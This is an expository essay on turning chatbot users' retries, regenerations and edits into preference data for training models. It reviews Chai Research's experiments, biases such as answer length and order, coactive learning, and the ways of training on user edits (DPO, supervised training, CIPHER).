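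A developer can't work out $c$ from how often people retry. Chai Research found that users of its app retried around 20% of answers. That rate fits a threshold of 0.2 and no curiosity, which would make 90% of retry pairs correct. It fits equally well with a threshold of 0.1 and a curiosity rate of 0.11, which would make 70% correct, or with no threshold and a curiosity rate of 0.2, which would make the pairs worthless.

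### Easy and hard prompts

Assuming that quality is evenly spread is less restrictive than it looks, because we can define $q$ as an answer's percentile among all the answers the model might give to the prompt, and percentiles are evenly spread by definition. The threshold $t$ is then the share of those answers that the user would reject.

The share of answers the user would reject, $t$, varies from one prompt to another. If a model would refuse a certain request every time, $t$ is 1 for that request, and a retry replaces one refusal with another. If the user would reject 80% of the model's answers, a retry pair is correct only 60% of the time, even when the user retries out of dislike for the first answer and not out of curiosity, because the second answer is likely to be bad as well.

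Hard prompts also generate most of the retries. Suppose users reject 5% of answers to 100 easy prompts and 80% of answers to 100 hard ones, and nobody retries out of curiosity. The log will contain 5 retries from the easy prompts and 80 from the hard ones, and about 53 of the 85 pairs, or 62%, will be correct. Kim and colleagues' participants gave repeating a prompt a low rating, which suggests that this is a real problem, although retyping a prompt, unlike regenerating, leaves the earlier answer in the conversation.

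Labeling only the rejected answer avoids this difficulty. In the example, users disliked all 85 answers, so the label "false" is correct for each. But a single label can't distinguish a bad answer from a hard prompt, whereas a pair compares two answers to the same prompt. Single labels are also wrong when users retry out of curiosity an answer they didn't dislike. With $t$ at 0.2, 83% of retried answers are below the threshold when $c$ is 0.05, but only 56% are when $c$ is 0.2.

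### The Chai experiments

The best-documented test of retries as training labels is still the 2023 work by Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research. Their chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on novels and other literature. It is tiny by current standards, so the size of the effects is mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between kinds of label is more useful.

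Each answer had a single label, 0 if the user regenerated it and 1 otherwise. A reward model built on GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, learned to predict this label from the answer and the conversation before it. The chatbot itself did not change. It wrote four candidate answers to each user message, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest.

Irvine and colleagues compared retry labels with continuation labels, which mark an answer as bad if the user left the conversation soon after it and as good otherwise. They randomly assigned users to a chatbot with or without a reward model and measured the average number of messages users sent per conversation.

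| Labels | Answers used for training | Change in conversation length |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | 1.5 million | +8.6% |
| Retry | 3 million | +9.0% |
| Retry | 6 million | +16.0% |
| Retry | 12 million | +20.6% |
| Continuation | 12 million | +50.9% |

The margins of error are about one and a half points, so retry labels clearly had an effect. The reward model was choosing among four answers to the same message, so information about which users or moments attract retries would not have helped it. The result is therefore evidence that people press regenerate at least partly because of what the answer contains.

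Continuation labels did much better on this test, but the test favoured them. It measured how long people talk, and a reward model trained on these labels learns to predict whether people will keep talking. Irvine and colleagues make this point, and they ran a longer experiment to find out whether retry labels helped in some other way.

For thirty days, separate groups of new users talked to a version of the chatbot that used one of three small reward models or none. One model predicted whether the conversation would continue, another whether the user would refrain from retrying, and the third whether both would happen. Retention is the share of users still using the chatbot on day 30. The figures are relative to the group with no reward model, so a 30% gain in retention would be a rise from, for example, 10% to 13%.

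| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

Retry labels barely lengthened conversations but roughly doubled the gain in retention. Whatever makes people regenerate an answer seems to be related to whether they come back, and conversation length doesn't measure it. The combined label did best, though its margin of error overlaps with that of retry labels alone, so adding continuation may not have helped.

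The middle column is harder to explain. The reward model trained on retries reduced retries slightly less than the one trained on continuation, which was trained without retry labels. The paper gives no margins of error, and the gap may well be due to chance. Still, we would expect a model trained to avoid retries to reduce them clearly more.

One possible explanation is that dissatisfied users sometimes retry and sometimes leave, so both kinds of label pick out many of the same bad answers. Another is that a single label is weak evidence about an answer, because a retry may reflect the scene instead. If retries cluster at dramatic moments, as MiniMax found on its own apps, a reward model can predict many of them by recognising a scene such as a confession. This would improve its predictions without helping it choose among four versions of the same confession.

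The retention figures are not a measure of answer quality. People return to a companionship app because it is entertaining or comforting, or out of habit, and a chatbot could keep them coming back with answers that a careful reader would think poor. Speed also affects engagement. When Irvine and colleagues delayed the chatbot's answers by two seconds without changing what it wrote, conversations became 6.1% shorter. They judged the systems by user behaviour alone, so the experiments can't show whether people would have preferred the selected answers in a side-by-side comparison.

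Another set of tests on the app used star ratings as labels. A reward model trained to predict whether an answer would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and one trained to predict at least three lengthened them by 9.8%. One trained to predict the maximum of four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which was within the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues concluded that avoiding bad answers matters more than finding the best ones. If so, retries are well suited for use as labels, because a retry that isn't due to curiosity marks a bad answer.

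Chai Research later used the method on a larger scale. One of its blog posts describes a dataset of 170 million answers with their retry, edit and end-of-conversation signals, from a service that was producing over 70 million answers a day. According to the company's own timeline, in June 2023 it deployed a reward model trained on 100 million signals to lower the retry rate and lengthen sessions.

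### Later work on retries

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test since. More recent accounts of training on user behaviour mention retries but either combine them with other signals or leave them out.

Kaon's *From Single-Turn RLHF to Temporal Preference Learning*, a company paper about chatbots for companionship and interactive fiction, recommends retry pairs. It calls regeneration a "natural A/B test" because the user, the context and the intention are the same for both answers. Keeping these the same solves the problem of the confession scene. But the comparison is misleading in one respect, because an A/B test assigns people to options at random, whereas the first answer in a retry pair is always one the user decided to replace. In the threshold model, that decision is the only reason the pair contains any information.

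Kaon treats the replaced answer as only weakly negative, and counts the new one as good if the user then keeps reading or chatting. It also advises scoring retry pairs with a reward model and filtering them before training. Filtering should remove some of the retries made out of curiosity, but it could also remove correct pairs that the reward model scores wrongly, and the reward model would learn most from those pairs. Kaon reports gains in retention from using reading time and continued chatting as signals, but gives no separate result for retry pairs.

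MiniMax also trains on regeneration patterns and the time people spend in the app. Before training, it discards signals below a minimum quality and corrects for systematic differences between the groups of users who produced them. It does not report how much regeneration patterns contribute on their own.

Meta seems to have made less use of regenerations. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper lists regenerating among the behaviours that indicate a user's experience, but not among the signals Meta tried, which were continuing the conversation, three emoji reactions and written feedback. Meta kept only continuation and the thumbs-up, and used both to select training examples. It relied mainly on trained annotators for preferences, because the signals from users remained noisy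 even after extensive filtering.

Academic work on correcting implicit feedback has concentrated on actions other than regenerating. Wang and colleagues propose a method that separates whether a user liked an answer from whether the user acted on it, and they tested it on simulated feedback with copying as their example. They assume that people copy an answer only if they like it. The equivalent assumption for retries would be that people regenerate an answer only if they dislike it, which sets $c$ to zero. A version for retries would need to estimate how often people regenerate answers they were happy with.

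## Is the answer a user keeps better than the ones shown before it?

The threshold model left out what the user does with the new answer. If someone stops retrying and uses the latest answer, that may be a reason to rank it above all the earlier ones.

### What stopping implies

Suppose a user presses regenerate three times, receives drafts A, B, C and D, and copies D. The simplest assumption is that the user has a fixed standard and stops at the first draft that meets it. D then meets the standard and the other three don't, so D > A, D > B and D > C. We can't rank A, B and C against each other, because the user rejected all three.

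A user who stops at the last of $k$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_k$ supplies $k-1$ pairs, each with $y_k$ as the preferred answer. Making a retry pair from every press of the button also yields $k-1$ pairs, but mostly different ones. For the tenant, they are B > A, C > B and D > C, and only D > C follows from the assumption. The other two compare drafts the tenant rejected, and their order is no more likely to be right than chance.

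The threshold model got only 90% of pairs right, even without curiosity, because in some pairs the user rejects both answers. If users reject a fifth of answers, the new answer is acceptable, and therefore better, 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time it is also rejected, and only half of those answers are better than the first. Using only answers that the user kept raises accuracy to 100%. If users also retry one acceptable answer in twenty out of curiosity, accuracy rises from 82% to 92%, and if they retry one in five, from 68% to 78%. The remaining errors come from users who had an acceptable answer, looked at another and didn't go back.

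Search companies have relied on a similar assumption. Li (2020), in *Handling Position Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Hotels Search*, describes a method used at Airbnb that trains only on results down to the last one the user clicked. It assumes that people read from the top and stop at the first result that suits them. This is doubtful for a list, because people can skip around, but it fits chat better because a user can't skip ahead to an answer the model hasn't written yet.

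### When standards fall or answers disappear

The less plausible part of the assumption is that the user's standard stays fixed. Someone on a third attempt may settle for a draft they would have rejected at the start. Suppose the user rejects the worst 60% of answers at first, the worst 40% on the second attempt and the worst 20% on the third, and keeps the third answer. That answer is better than the second 94% of the time but better than the first only 83% of the time. If the user is tired enough to accept any third answer, the figures fall to 80% and 70%. The comparison with the first answer is the least reliable because the user held that answer to the highest standard, and it is also the answer they are most likely to have forgotten.

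Waiting probably contributes to this fatigue. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. When the first answers took twice as long as usual, the chance that the visitor asked a second question fell by 1.3 percentage points, from about 23%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. The study measured follow-up questions rather than regenerations, but if slow answers also discourage retries, people will settle for worse answers from slow models than from fast ones.

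Keeping the last answer is even weaker evidence of preference if it is the only one left, as ZhurinovBeket complained was the case in ChatGPT. In another forum post, *Restore previous-version toggles after Retry / Try again in ChatGPT Web*, a user says they often retry because an answer is partly useful, and they want to combine the best sections of several attempts. If a user who can't go back prefers the first answer after seeing the second, the log will still show them stopping at the second.

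The same post says that people now have to copy any answer they value before pressing retry. A copy followed by a retry is therefore a sign that the first answer was worth saving, so a developer should not treat it as simply rejected. The post also predicts that people will retry less if they risk losing something useful. That would reduce retries made out of curiosity, so hiding old answers could make a retry stronger evidence against the first answer. It could also make a user's decision to stop at the last answer weaker evidence in that answer's favor.

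Someone replying to ZhurinovBeket suggested typing "regenerate" as a message instead. This keeps both answers on the screen, but the second is no longer an independent attempt at the same prompt.

### Going back to an earlier answer

Some interfaces, such as GitHub's and Google's, keep old versions, so a user can look at four drafts, A to D, then return to B and copy it. This supports B > A, B > C and B > D, and is much better evidence than stopping at D, because the user saw all four drafts before choosing and had to do something to get B back. D was already on the screen, so an inattentive user would have kept it. "Click > Skip Above" was informative for a similar reason, because it counted only choices that went against the order on the page.

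Retries made out of curiosity also become useful preference data when users can go back to an earlier answer. A user who liked the first answer, looked at a second and kept the one they preferred has compared the two. Without the option to go back, the retry pair would mark the second answer as better even if the user preferred the first.

Switching back to an earlier answer doesn't show that the user prefers it, because they may only be looking at it again. The developer also needs to log what the user does next, such as copying that answer or continuing the conversation from it. The dataset needs to include cases where the user stopped at the latest answer as well, because otherwise it would contain only cases where the user preferred an earlier one.

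### When the retry comes from a different model

A retry pair always marks the later answer as better. Whether this does any harm depends on where the later answer came from.

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model writes answer $y$ to a given prompt, and $\rho(y)$ the probability that a user who sees $y$ presses regenerate. The log will contain answer $a$ followed by answer $b$ with a frequency proportional to $\pi(a)\,\rho(a)\,\pi(b)$. It will contain $b$ followed by $a$ with a frequency proportional to $\pi(b)\,\rho(b)\,\pi(a)$. Dividing one by the other cancels the model's probabilities and leaves $\rho(a)/\rho(b)$. A reward model fitted to enough of these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula therefore learns

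$$r(b) - r(a) = \log\frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(b)}$$

so answers score higher the less often people retry them. If users retried at random, $\rho$ would be the same for every answer and all the scores would be equal. This is why the rule that the later answer wins adds noise but no bias when one model writes both answers.

Now let a second model, with probabilities $\pi_2$, handle the retries while the original, $\pi_1$, writes the first answers. The probabilities no longer cancel:

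$$r(b) - r(a) = \log\frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(b)} + \log\frac{\pi_2(b)}{\pi_1(b)} - \log\frac{\pi_2(a)}{\pi_1(a)}$$

The two added terms reward an answer for being typical of the second model. Suppose the first model uses a bulleted list in 20% of its answers and the second in 60%, and users retry at random. Only the second answer has a list in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs, and only the first has one in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. When exactly one answer has a list, that answer therefore wins six times out of seven in the training data, although users expressed no preference for lists.

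Training will reward any consistent difference between retries and first answers. If retries run at a higher temperature, a setting that makes the model choose less likely words more often, training will reward unusual wording. If the log counts "More Concise" as a retry, training will reward short answers. If users stop an answer midway and then regenerate it, the rejected texts will be fragments and training will reward length. Some of those stops are unrelated to quality, since OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to stop and regenerate when a response hangs.

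GitHub suggests switching models on a retry either for deeper reasoning or for a faster response. A stronger model's answers may well be better, but these pairs mix the qualities that make them better with unrelated differences between the models. The simplest remedy is to train only on pairs whose two answers share the same model, settings and instructions. If a product must use two models, it can choose at random which one answers first and use the other for the retry. Each model's habits then appear equally often in first and second place, so the added terms cancel.

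### What sways people who compare answers

Even with identical settings, people may choose an answer because of how it looks or how it arrives. The best measurements of this effect come from websites where people vote between two answers on the screen.

Whether an answer appears on the left or right seems to matter little. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from compar:IA and found that the answer labelled A won 49.94% of the time, although they link this even split to how the dataset was balanced. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in Indian languages, repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the options flipped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. However, *Style Over Substance* (2023) found that order affected human judges.

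Results for shorter texts are mixed too. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) studied the row of short options that Bing offers for narrowing a query. They compared click rates when two neighbouring options had swapped places. The same option drew more clicks in the earlier place in 47% to 58% of cases, depending on the number of options and which two had swapped. A figure of 50% would mean that order had no effect. The size of an option strongly predicted clicks.

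These experiments show the options at the same time, whereas a retry shows one answer after the other. We therefore can't use the experiments to determine whether people favour the newest answer or the one they read first.

Length has a much clearer effect. In *RSI Arena* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues had people compare chat models that AI agents had trained, and the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the answers were of similar length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. Part of this effect comes from differences between models, since the better-rated ones tended to write more. Chen and colleagues held the two competing models fixed, which is more relevant to retries from a single model, and found that doubling an answer's length raised its chance of winning by roughly 10 percentage points.

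Formatting is hard to separate from length because long answers tend to have more of it. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated the effects together while holding the model fixed. In an otherwise even contest, a one-standard-deviation advantage in bold text would raise an answer's chance of winning to about 53%, and the same advantage in length would raise it to about 52%. Varied vocabulary had a slightly larger effect than either. The estimates are not very stable. In the first round of votes that Huang and colleagues collected, lists and bold text had larger coefficients than length. In the second, length had the largest coefficient and bold text had no detectable effect.

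Some of this preference is reasonable, since a longer answer may be more complete and headings can make it easier to use. But a developer who wants to reward completeness should be careful with pairs in which the longer answer usually wins. After the AI agents in Huang and colleagues' study received the votes on their models, one agent retrained its model so that the median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens (words or word fragments), and that model's rating rose more than any other's. Another model gained almost 100 points with almost no change in length, so ratings could also improve without longer answers.

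The way an answer appears on screen can change how people vote on it. To save money, compar:IA began answering some repeated questions with stored text. It randomly showed visitors either a new answer, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it, or a stored one, which appeared almost at once. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received votes both ways. These texts won 57% of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared almost at once. Voters were also more likely to call the same text superficial or incorrect in the second case. A product that serves stored text for either answer in a retry pair could distort its preference data in the same way.

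Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones did not win votes detectably more or less often. Speed may matter more when people use one system at a time. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 25 of 54 participants gave fast responses as the main reason for choosing their favourite agent.

The suggestions people accept can also differ from the ones that help them. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers coded faster with the 34-billion-parameter CodeLlama model than with the 7-billion-parameter one, yet they accepted 5% of the larger model's suggestions and 9% of the smaller one's. The difference in acceptance rates could be due to chance, but the rates didn't reflect the larger model's advantage. The paper lists a slight delay in the larger model's chat responses as one possible reason people liked it less.

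Developers sometimes ask another model to check preference pairs, which introduces different biases. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), the order of the two texts decided a median of 40% of the models' choices. The model judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first answer in every language tested, and some favoured longer answers considerably more than people did. The model judge in *PARIKSHA* was about as consistent as the people, so the problem varies by model and task. A developer who uses a judge to compare a rejected answer with its replacement should run the comparison in both orders and discard the pair if the verdict changes.

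### Asking for the comparison directly

A product can ask users to compare answers instead of inferring a comparison from their retries. The smallest change is to add a question after the retry. At some point ChatGPT asked users whether the new response was better, worse or the same. Users can then say that the first answer was better, which an ordinary retry pair never records, and those who retried out of curiosity can choose "same" or "worse".

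Asking users whether a regenerated answer is better only makes sense if there was a first answer. In a forum post, *Extend*, a user describes regenerating after server errors and being unable to say whether the response had improved. Ibrahim's *Enhancing ChatGPT Feedback Accuracy* proposes an extra option for this case, but the software should be able to detect the failed response and skip the question. A harder problem is that the original answer is always shown before the regenerated one, so any preference for newer answers remains in the data. The old answer may also no longer be on screen when the user is asked to compare them.

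Showing two answers side by side in random order solves both problems. Google does this occasionally in AI Studio, its tool for developers. But it interrupts people who wanted one answer. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, another forum post, a user describes deleting the chat when ChatGPT asks for a comparison. In *Stupid Feature*, a user complains of having to choose between answers that were almost identical or both wrong. These are only individual complaints, but forced choices could affect a lot of data. When Huang and colleagues let people vote for a tie or for "both are bad", 22% of the accepted votes in the first round went to one of the two. Without those options, these voters would have had to leave or pick a winner they didn't believe in.

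*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor extension that collects direct comparisons without asking programmers a question. It shows two suggested completions, one above the other, in random order. The programmer presses one key to insert the top one or another to insert the bottom one, or ignores both and keeps typing. As with other implicit feedback, the choice is part of the work, but here the programmer sees both options when choosing.

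The extension waits until both completions are ready, so a model gains no advantage from being faster. But programmers were less likely to accept either completion when the pair was slow. Over three months the extension served 4.5 million suggestions and collected 11,604 votes, or about one for every 390 suggestions. The design also suits a few lines of code better than two long essays, which take time to read and don't fit well side by side on a screen.

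Showing several drafts at once could yield more preference pairs from each choice if the user reads them all, but people may not treat the drafts equally. *Grounded Copilot* (2022) observed programmers using a panel of suggestions from GitHub's coding assistant. Some believed the list was ranked, with the suggestion closest to what they wanted at the top. Joachims and colleagues suspected the same trust in users of Google. Shuffling the drafts would stop this belief from consistently favouring one kind of draft. Other programmers took pieces from several suggestions, so they had no single preferred draft.

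## What does a user's edit reveal?

A retry suggests that something was wrong with an answer, but an edit also shows where the problem was and what the user wanted instead. The tenant kept two of draft B's four sentences and rewrote the other two, so we can tell that "The heating has stopped working" was too vague for them and that "Please send someone when you can" wasn't urgent enough.

The two texts in an edit pair are also much more alike than those in a retry pair. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2024) criticises the usual practice of asking people to choose between two separately written answers, because the answers can differ in many ways at once and be equally flawed. Retry pairs have the same weakness. Draft B was shorter and less formal than draft A, and the pair doesn't show which difference mattered to the tenant.

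Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, point out that the order is also different. An annotator has to work out which of two existing texts is better, whereas an editor starts with one text, decides to improve it, and writes the second for that purpose. The label on an edit pair should therefore be right unless the editor fails to make the text better. The tenant had read B before writing B′, so the label doesn't depend on luck as it does for a retry pair.

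### Edits that improve a text without perfecting it

In coactive learning, the edited text only has to be better than the draft. Tucker and colleagues measure how much better with a condition they call α-informative feedback. If $y$ is the draft, $\bar{y}$ the edited text, $y^*$ the best possible answer and $R^*$ the user's private score, the condition is

$$R^*(x,\bar{y}) - R^*(x,y) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big(R^*(x,y^*) - R^*(x,y)\big) - \xi$$

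Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves, and $\xi$ is slack for edits that fall short of that share. Suppose the tenant would score B at 6, B′ at 7 and an ideal email at 10. The edit gains one of the four available points, so it meets the condition with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no slack. If the tenant had accidentally lowered the email's score to 5, the same $\alpha$ would require a slack of 2.

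The learner doesn't need to know $\alpha$. It keeps a scoring function $h$, shows the user whichever text $h$ scores highest, and updates $h$ after each edit. Its regret is the average gap between the drafts it showed and the best possible answers, and over $T$ rounds it satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(R^*(x_t,y_t^*) - R^*(x_t,y_t)\big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t$$

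where $\Delta_t$ is the loss of $h$ on the pair from round $t$.

The proof begins by rearranging the first condition, which shows that a draft's gap from the ideal is at most $1/\alpha$ times the sum of the edit's improvement and the slack. The learner chose the draft because $h$ scored it at least as high as any other text, including the user's edited version. So whenever an edit improves the draft, $h$ failed to rank the better text higher, and its loss equals the size of the improvement. If $h$ learns to rank such pairs well enough that its average loss approaches zero, the average gap must shrink too, except for what the slack allows. With $\alpha = 0.25$, no slack and an average improvement of 0.1 points per edit, the drafts are at most 0.4 points below ideal on average.

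Edits that improve the text only slightly therefore weaken the guarantee by a constant factor, but they still move the learner toward the user's preferences. Slack is more serious because more data doesn't remove it. Users add slack when they make a text worse or accept a poor draft unchanged.

A language model can't score every possible text, so Tucker and colleagues' algorithm, CoRLL, samples one or more answers and shows the user the one with the highest DPO score under the policy. It then uses DPO to train the policy on the pair made up of that answer and the user's edited version.

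They tested it with simulated users. For each task they trained an expert model on existing preference data and treated its scores as the user's preferences. One kind of simulated user drew several answers from the expert and returned the one that improved on the draft the least. Another kept the draft but had the expert rewrite its last 5 to 20 tokens. The policy improved with both kinds of feedback.

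GPT-4 then compared the trained models with the untrained ones. For summaries of Reddit posts, it preferred the model trained on minimal improvements 67% of the time, and a model trained on choices between two of its own answers 56% of the time. On a general assistant task, the figures were 59% and 54%. In another run, the simulated user returned its best attempt even when the draft was better. The win rates hardly changed, although these errors became more common as the policy improved and its drafts became harder to beat, eventually exceeding 35% of pairs on summaries and 45% on the assistant task.

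The comparison favours coactive feedback because its preferred texts came from the expert, while the other model was trained only on its own answers. The replacements behind these win rates were also entirely new answers, so they poorly represent smaller edits, such as changing two sentences in an email.

### Three ways to train on one edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to use the same edit. A model can be trained on the original and edited responses as a pair, trained to imitate the edited response, or trained with the edit as a penalty.

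DPO compares the log-probabilities of the two emails in the edit pair, so the words before the first change cancel out and training concentrates on the places where the emails differ.

Supervised training on B′ raises the probability of every word in it, including the two sentences the tenant left unchanged. The record no longer contains B, so the model can't learn what the tenant rejected.

If the developer treats an edit as a penalty, only its size matters. Misra and colleagues measure size with Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Counted in words, without punctuation, the tenant's first change has a distance of 5, because "in" replaces "has", and "flat", "4", "on" and "Monday" are new. The second also has a distance of 5, because it keeps only "someone". The developer trains a model to predict this total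 of 10 from the prompt and draft B, then trains the policy with reinforcement learning to write drafts with a low predicted distance. The policy never trains on the words of B′, but it can learn from drafts that users left unedited, which have a distance of zero.

To compare the three methods, Misra and colleagues make two assumptions about users. The first is that users change one text into another more often than the reverse, in proportion to how much likelier the second text is under the ideal policy $\pi^*$:

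$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

where $q(y' \mid x, y)$ is the probability that a user edits $y$ into $y'$. If the ideal policy is four times as likely to write B′ as B, users turn B into B′ four times as often as they turn B′ into B. Under this assumption, edit pairs follow the Bradley-Terry model, which justifies training on them with DPO. It would be hard to check on real logs, because a model would rarely write B′ in the first place and give someone the chance to change it into B.

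The second assumption is that a user will turn any draft into the ideal answer with probability at least $\gamma$. One round of editing then reduces the distance between the model's answers and the ideal ones by at least a fraction $\gamma$.

The table below shows how many edits are enough for each method to come within $\varepsilon$ of the ideal policy, leaving out constants. $N$ is the number of policies that training could choose from, $M$ the number of possible cost models and $\delta$ the accepted chance of failure.

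| Use of the edit | Edits needed, in proportion to | Gap that more data can't close |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $\log(N/\delta)\,/\,\varepsilon^2$ | up to an amount that grows with $(1-\gamma)\,D$ |
| Preference pair | $C_P \log(N/\delta)\,/\,(\beta^2 s^2 \varepsilon^2)$ | none |
| Cost | $\big(\log(N/\delta) + C_R^2\, d \log(M/\delta)\big)\,/\,\varepsilon^2$ | none |

Supervised training teaches the model to write what users produce after one round of editing, so it outperforms the alternatives when users edit thoroughly or when $D$, the distance between the original policy and the ideal one, is small. If users fix only part of each draft, the model will learn to write partly fixed drafts, no matter how much data it is trained on.

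Preference training has no such limit, but it needs pairs that cover the differences between the candidate policies. $C_P$ is large when the pairs don't cover them, and $s$ becomes very small when the policy can move far from its starting point. The cost method performs best when the other two do badly, provided that the original model already writes good answers often enough (a small $C_R$) and the cost is simple to predict (a small $d$). Its bound doesn't need the assumption about how often users reverse each other's edits.

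### Tests of the three methods

Misra and colleagues tested the first two methods on summarising and email-writing tasks from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). Each type of document has a hidden list of preferences, such as "second person narrative, brief, show emotions", and a language model plays the user and edits drafts to fit the list. The simulated user was either thorough, applying every preference on the list, or partial, applying a random few.

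The training logs contained 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows how much a thorough user edited new drafts, measured as the average edit distance per word or punctuation mark in the draft, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough user's log | Summaries, partial user's log | Emails, thorough user's log | Emails, partial user's log |
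|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, supervised training on summaries worked much better with edits from a thorough user than with edits from a user who only partially corrected the text. The theory doesn't explain why DPO on the thorough user's edits produced worse summaries than no training. DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions before measuring anything.

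Adding the two losses gave by far the best summaries, but DPO alone was as good or better on emails. The last row is a method that tries each of the three trained models on live users and increasingly picks the one whose drafts they edit least. Misra and colleagues emphasise that this method's largest gap from the best result in any column, 0.159, was the smallest of any method. The largest gap for the added losses was 0.161, which is not meaningfully different. Misra and colleagues analysed the cost method but did not run it.

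Experiments with human edits also favour combining the two losses. Berger and colleagues used 7,000 German and 9,290 Russian machine translations that people had corrected (post-edited). Supervised training on the corrected versions also made the flawed originals more likely, even though the training didn't include them, because the two texts are so similar. In Russian, the likelihood of the originals rose more than that of the corrections.

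Before supervised training, the model gave the correction a higher probability than the original in 58% of German test pairs. That share rose to 62% after supervised training and to 70% when preference training followed. In both languages, combining the two methods also produced the highest translation quality scores, although these came from automatic measures rather than readers.

### Describing the preference in words

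All three methods change the model's weights. Gao and colleagues instead have a language model describe the user's preferences and add the description to later prompts. They call the framework PRELUDE and their algorithm for it CIPHER. They chose this approach because training a separate model for every user would be expensive and might undo the results of safety testing, and because users can read and correct a written description.

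For each new request, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier requests and retrieves the preferences it inferred from them. A language model merges these into one description, and the assistant writes a draft with that description in its prompt. If the user changes the draft by more than a small amount, the language model writes an explanation of the edit, which CIPHER stores for later. Otherwise, CIPHER stores the description from the prompt.

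It might infer "gives exact places and dates, asks for action by a deadline" from the tenant's edit. It would follow that description in the next email to Ms Okafor, but would probably retrieve a different one for a message to a friend. A tenant who thought deadlines sounded rude in most emails could delete the part about deadlines.

In tests of 200 requests per task, GPT-4 played the user. The figures are the total edit distance in tokens.

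| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all requests, updated after every edit | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits in the prompt (best version) | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER (best version) | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preferences in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 31% on summaries and 73% on emails. Using a single description of the user's preferences for every kind of document made summaries worse than no learning, so preferences inferred from one task can worsen results on another.

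The descriptions were less accurate than the reduction in editing would suggest. On emails, the version that needed the least editing produced a description closest to the right document type's preferences only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, suggest this is partly because many of the hidden preferences overlap and some, such as "clear", describe what a language model does anyway. They also found only a moderate correlation (−0.43) between a description's accuracy and the edit distance, which varied considerably even between drafts written from identical preferences.

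The simulated user is another limitation. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to edit a draft, it always changed something, so they first had it decide whether the draft already met the preferences. A draft that only roughly met them could therefore pass without an edit, which gave the learner no signal for further improvement.

In a small follow-up with human participants, seven judges compared CIPHER's summaries with those from the method that puts past edits in the prompt, and the majority preferred CIPHER's in 73% of the pairs. Three people also edited a mix of summaries and left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 77% of those written from the true preferences. But the researchers told these three which preferences to apply, so the test doesn't show whether CIPHER can discover what a person wants.

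Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' alternative, PROSE, learns from texts that the user writes without seeing a draft. It revises its description of the user's preferences until the model's attempt resembles the user's text, then drops any part that the user's other texts don't support. PROSE beat CIPHER by 33% on their benchmark, where GPT-4o played the user. A draft can't influence these texts, but an assistant won't collect many of them if people use it to avoid writing.

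### Corrections, taste and new information

The prompt didn't mention flat 4, Monday or a Friday deadline, so the model couldn't have included them, and neither of the tenant's edits necessarily shows that draft B was badly written. A developer who trains on B′ as an answer to the original prompt, either as a target or as the preferred half of a pair, rewards the model for inventing a flat number and a date. The useful lesson is that an email reporting a fault should include where and when it happened, and the assistant should ask for those details if the prompt doesn't give them. CIPHER's written description could capture that lesson, since it can include "gives exact dates" without including "Monday".

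*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same mixture with an assistant for organising seminars. A student edits an invitation to fix the date format and to add that his advisor recommended the speaker. The assistant uses his date format in the next invitation, as he wants, but repeating the advisor's recommendation there could make the email false. The two changes look alike in the log, and only someone who knows the circumstances can tell them apart.

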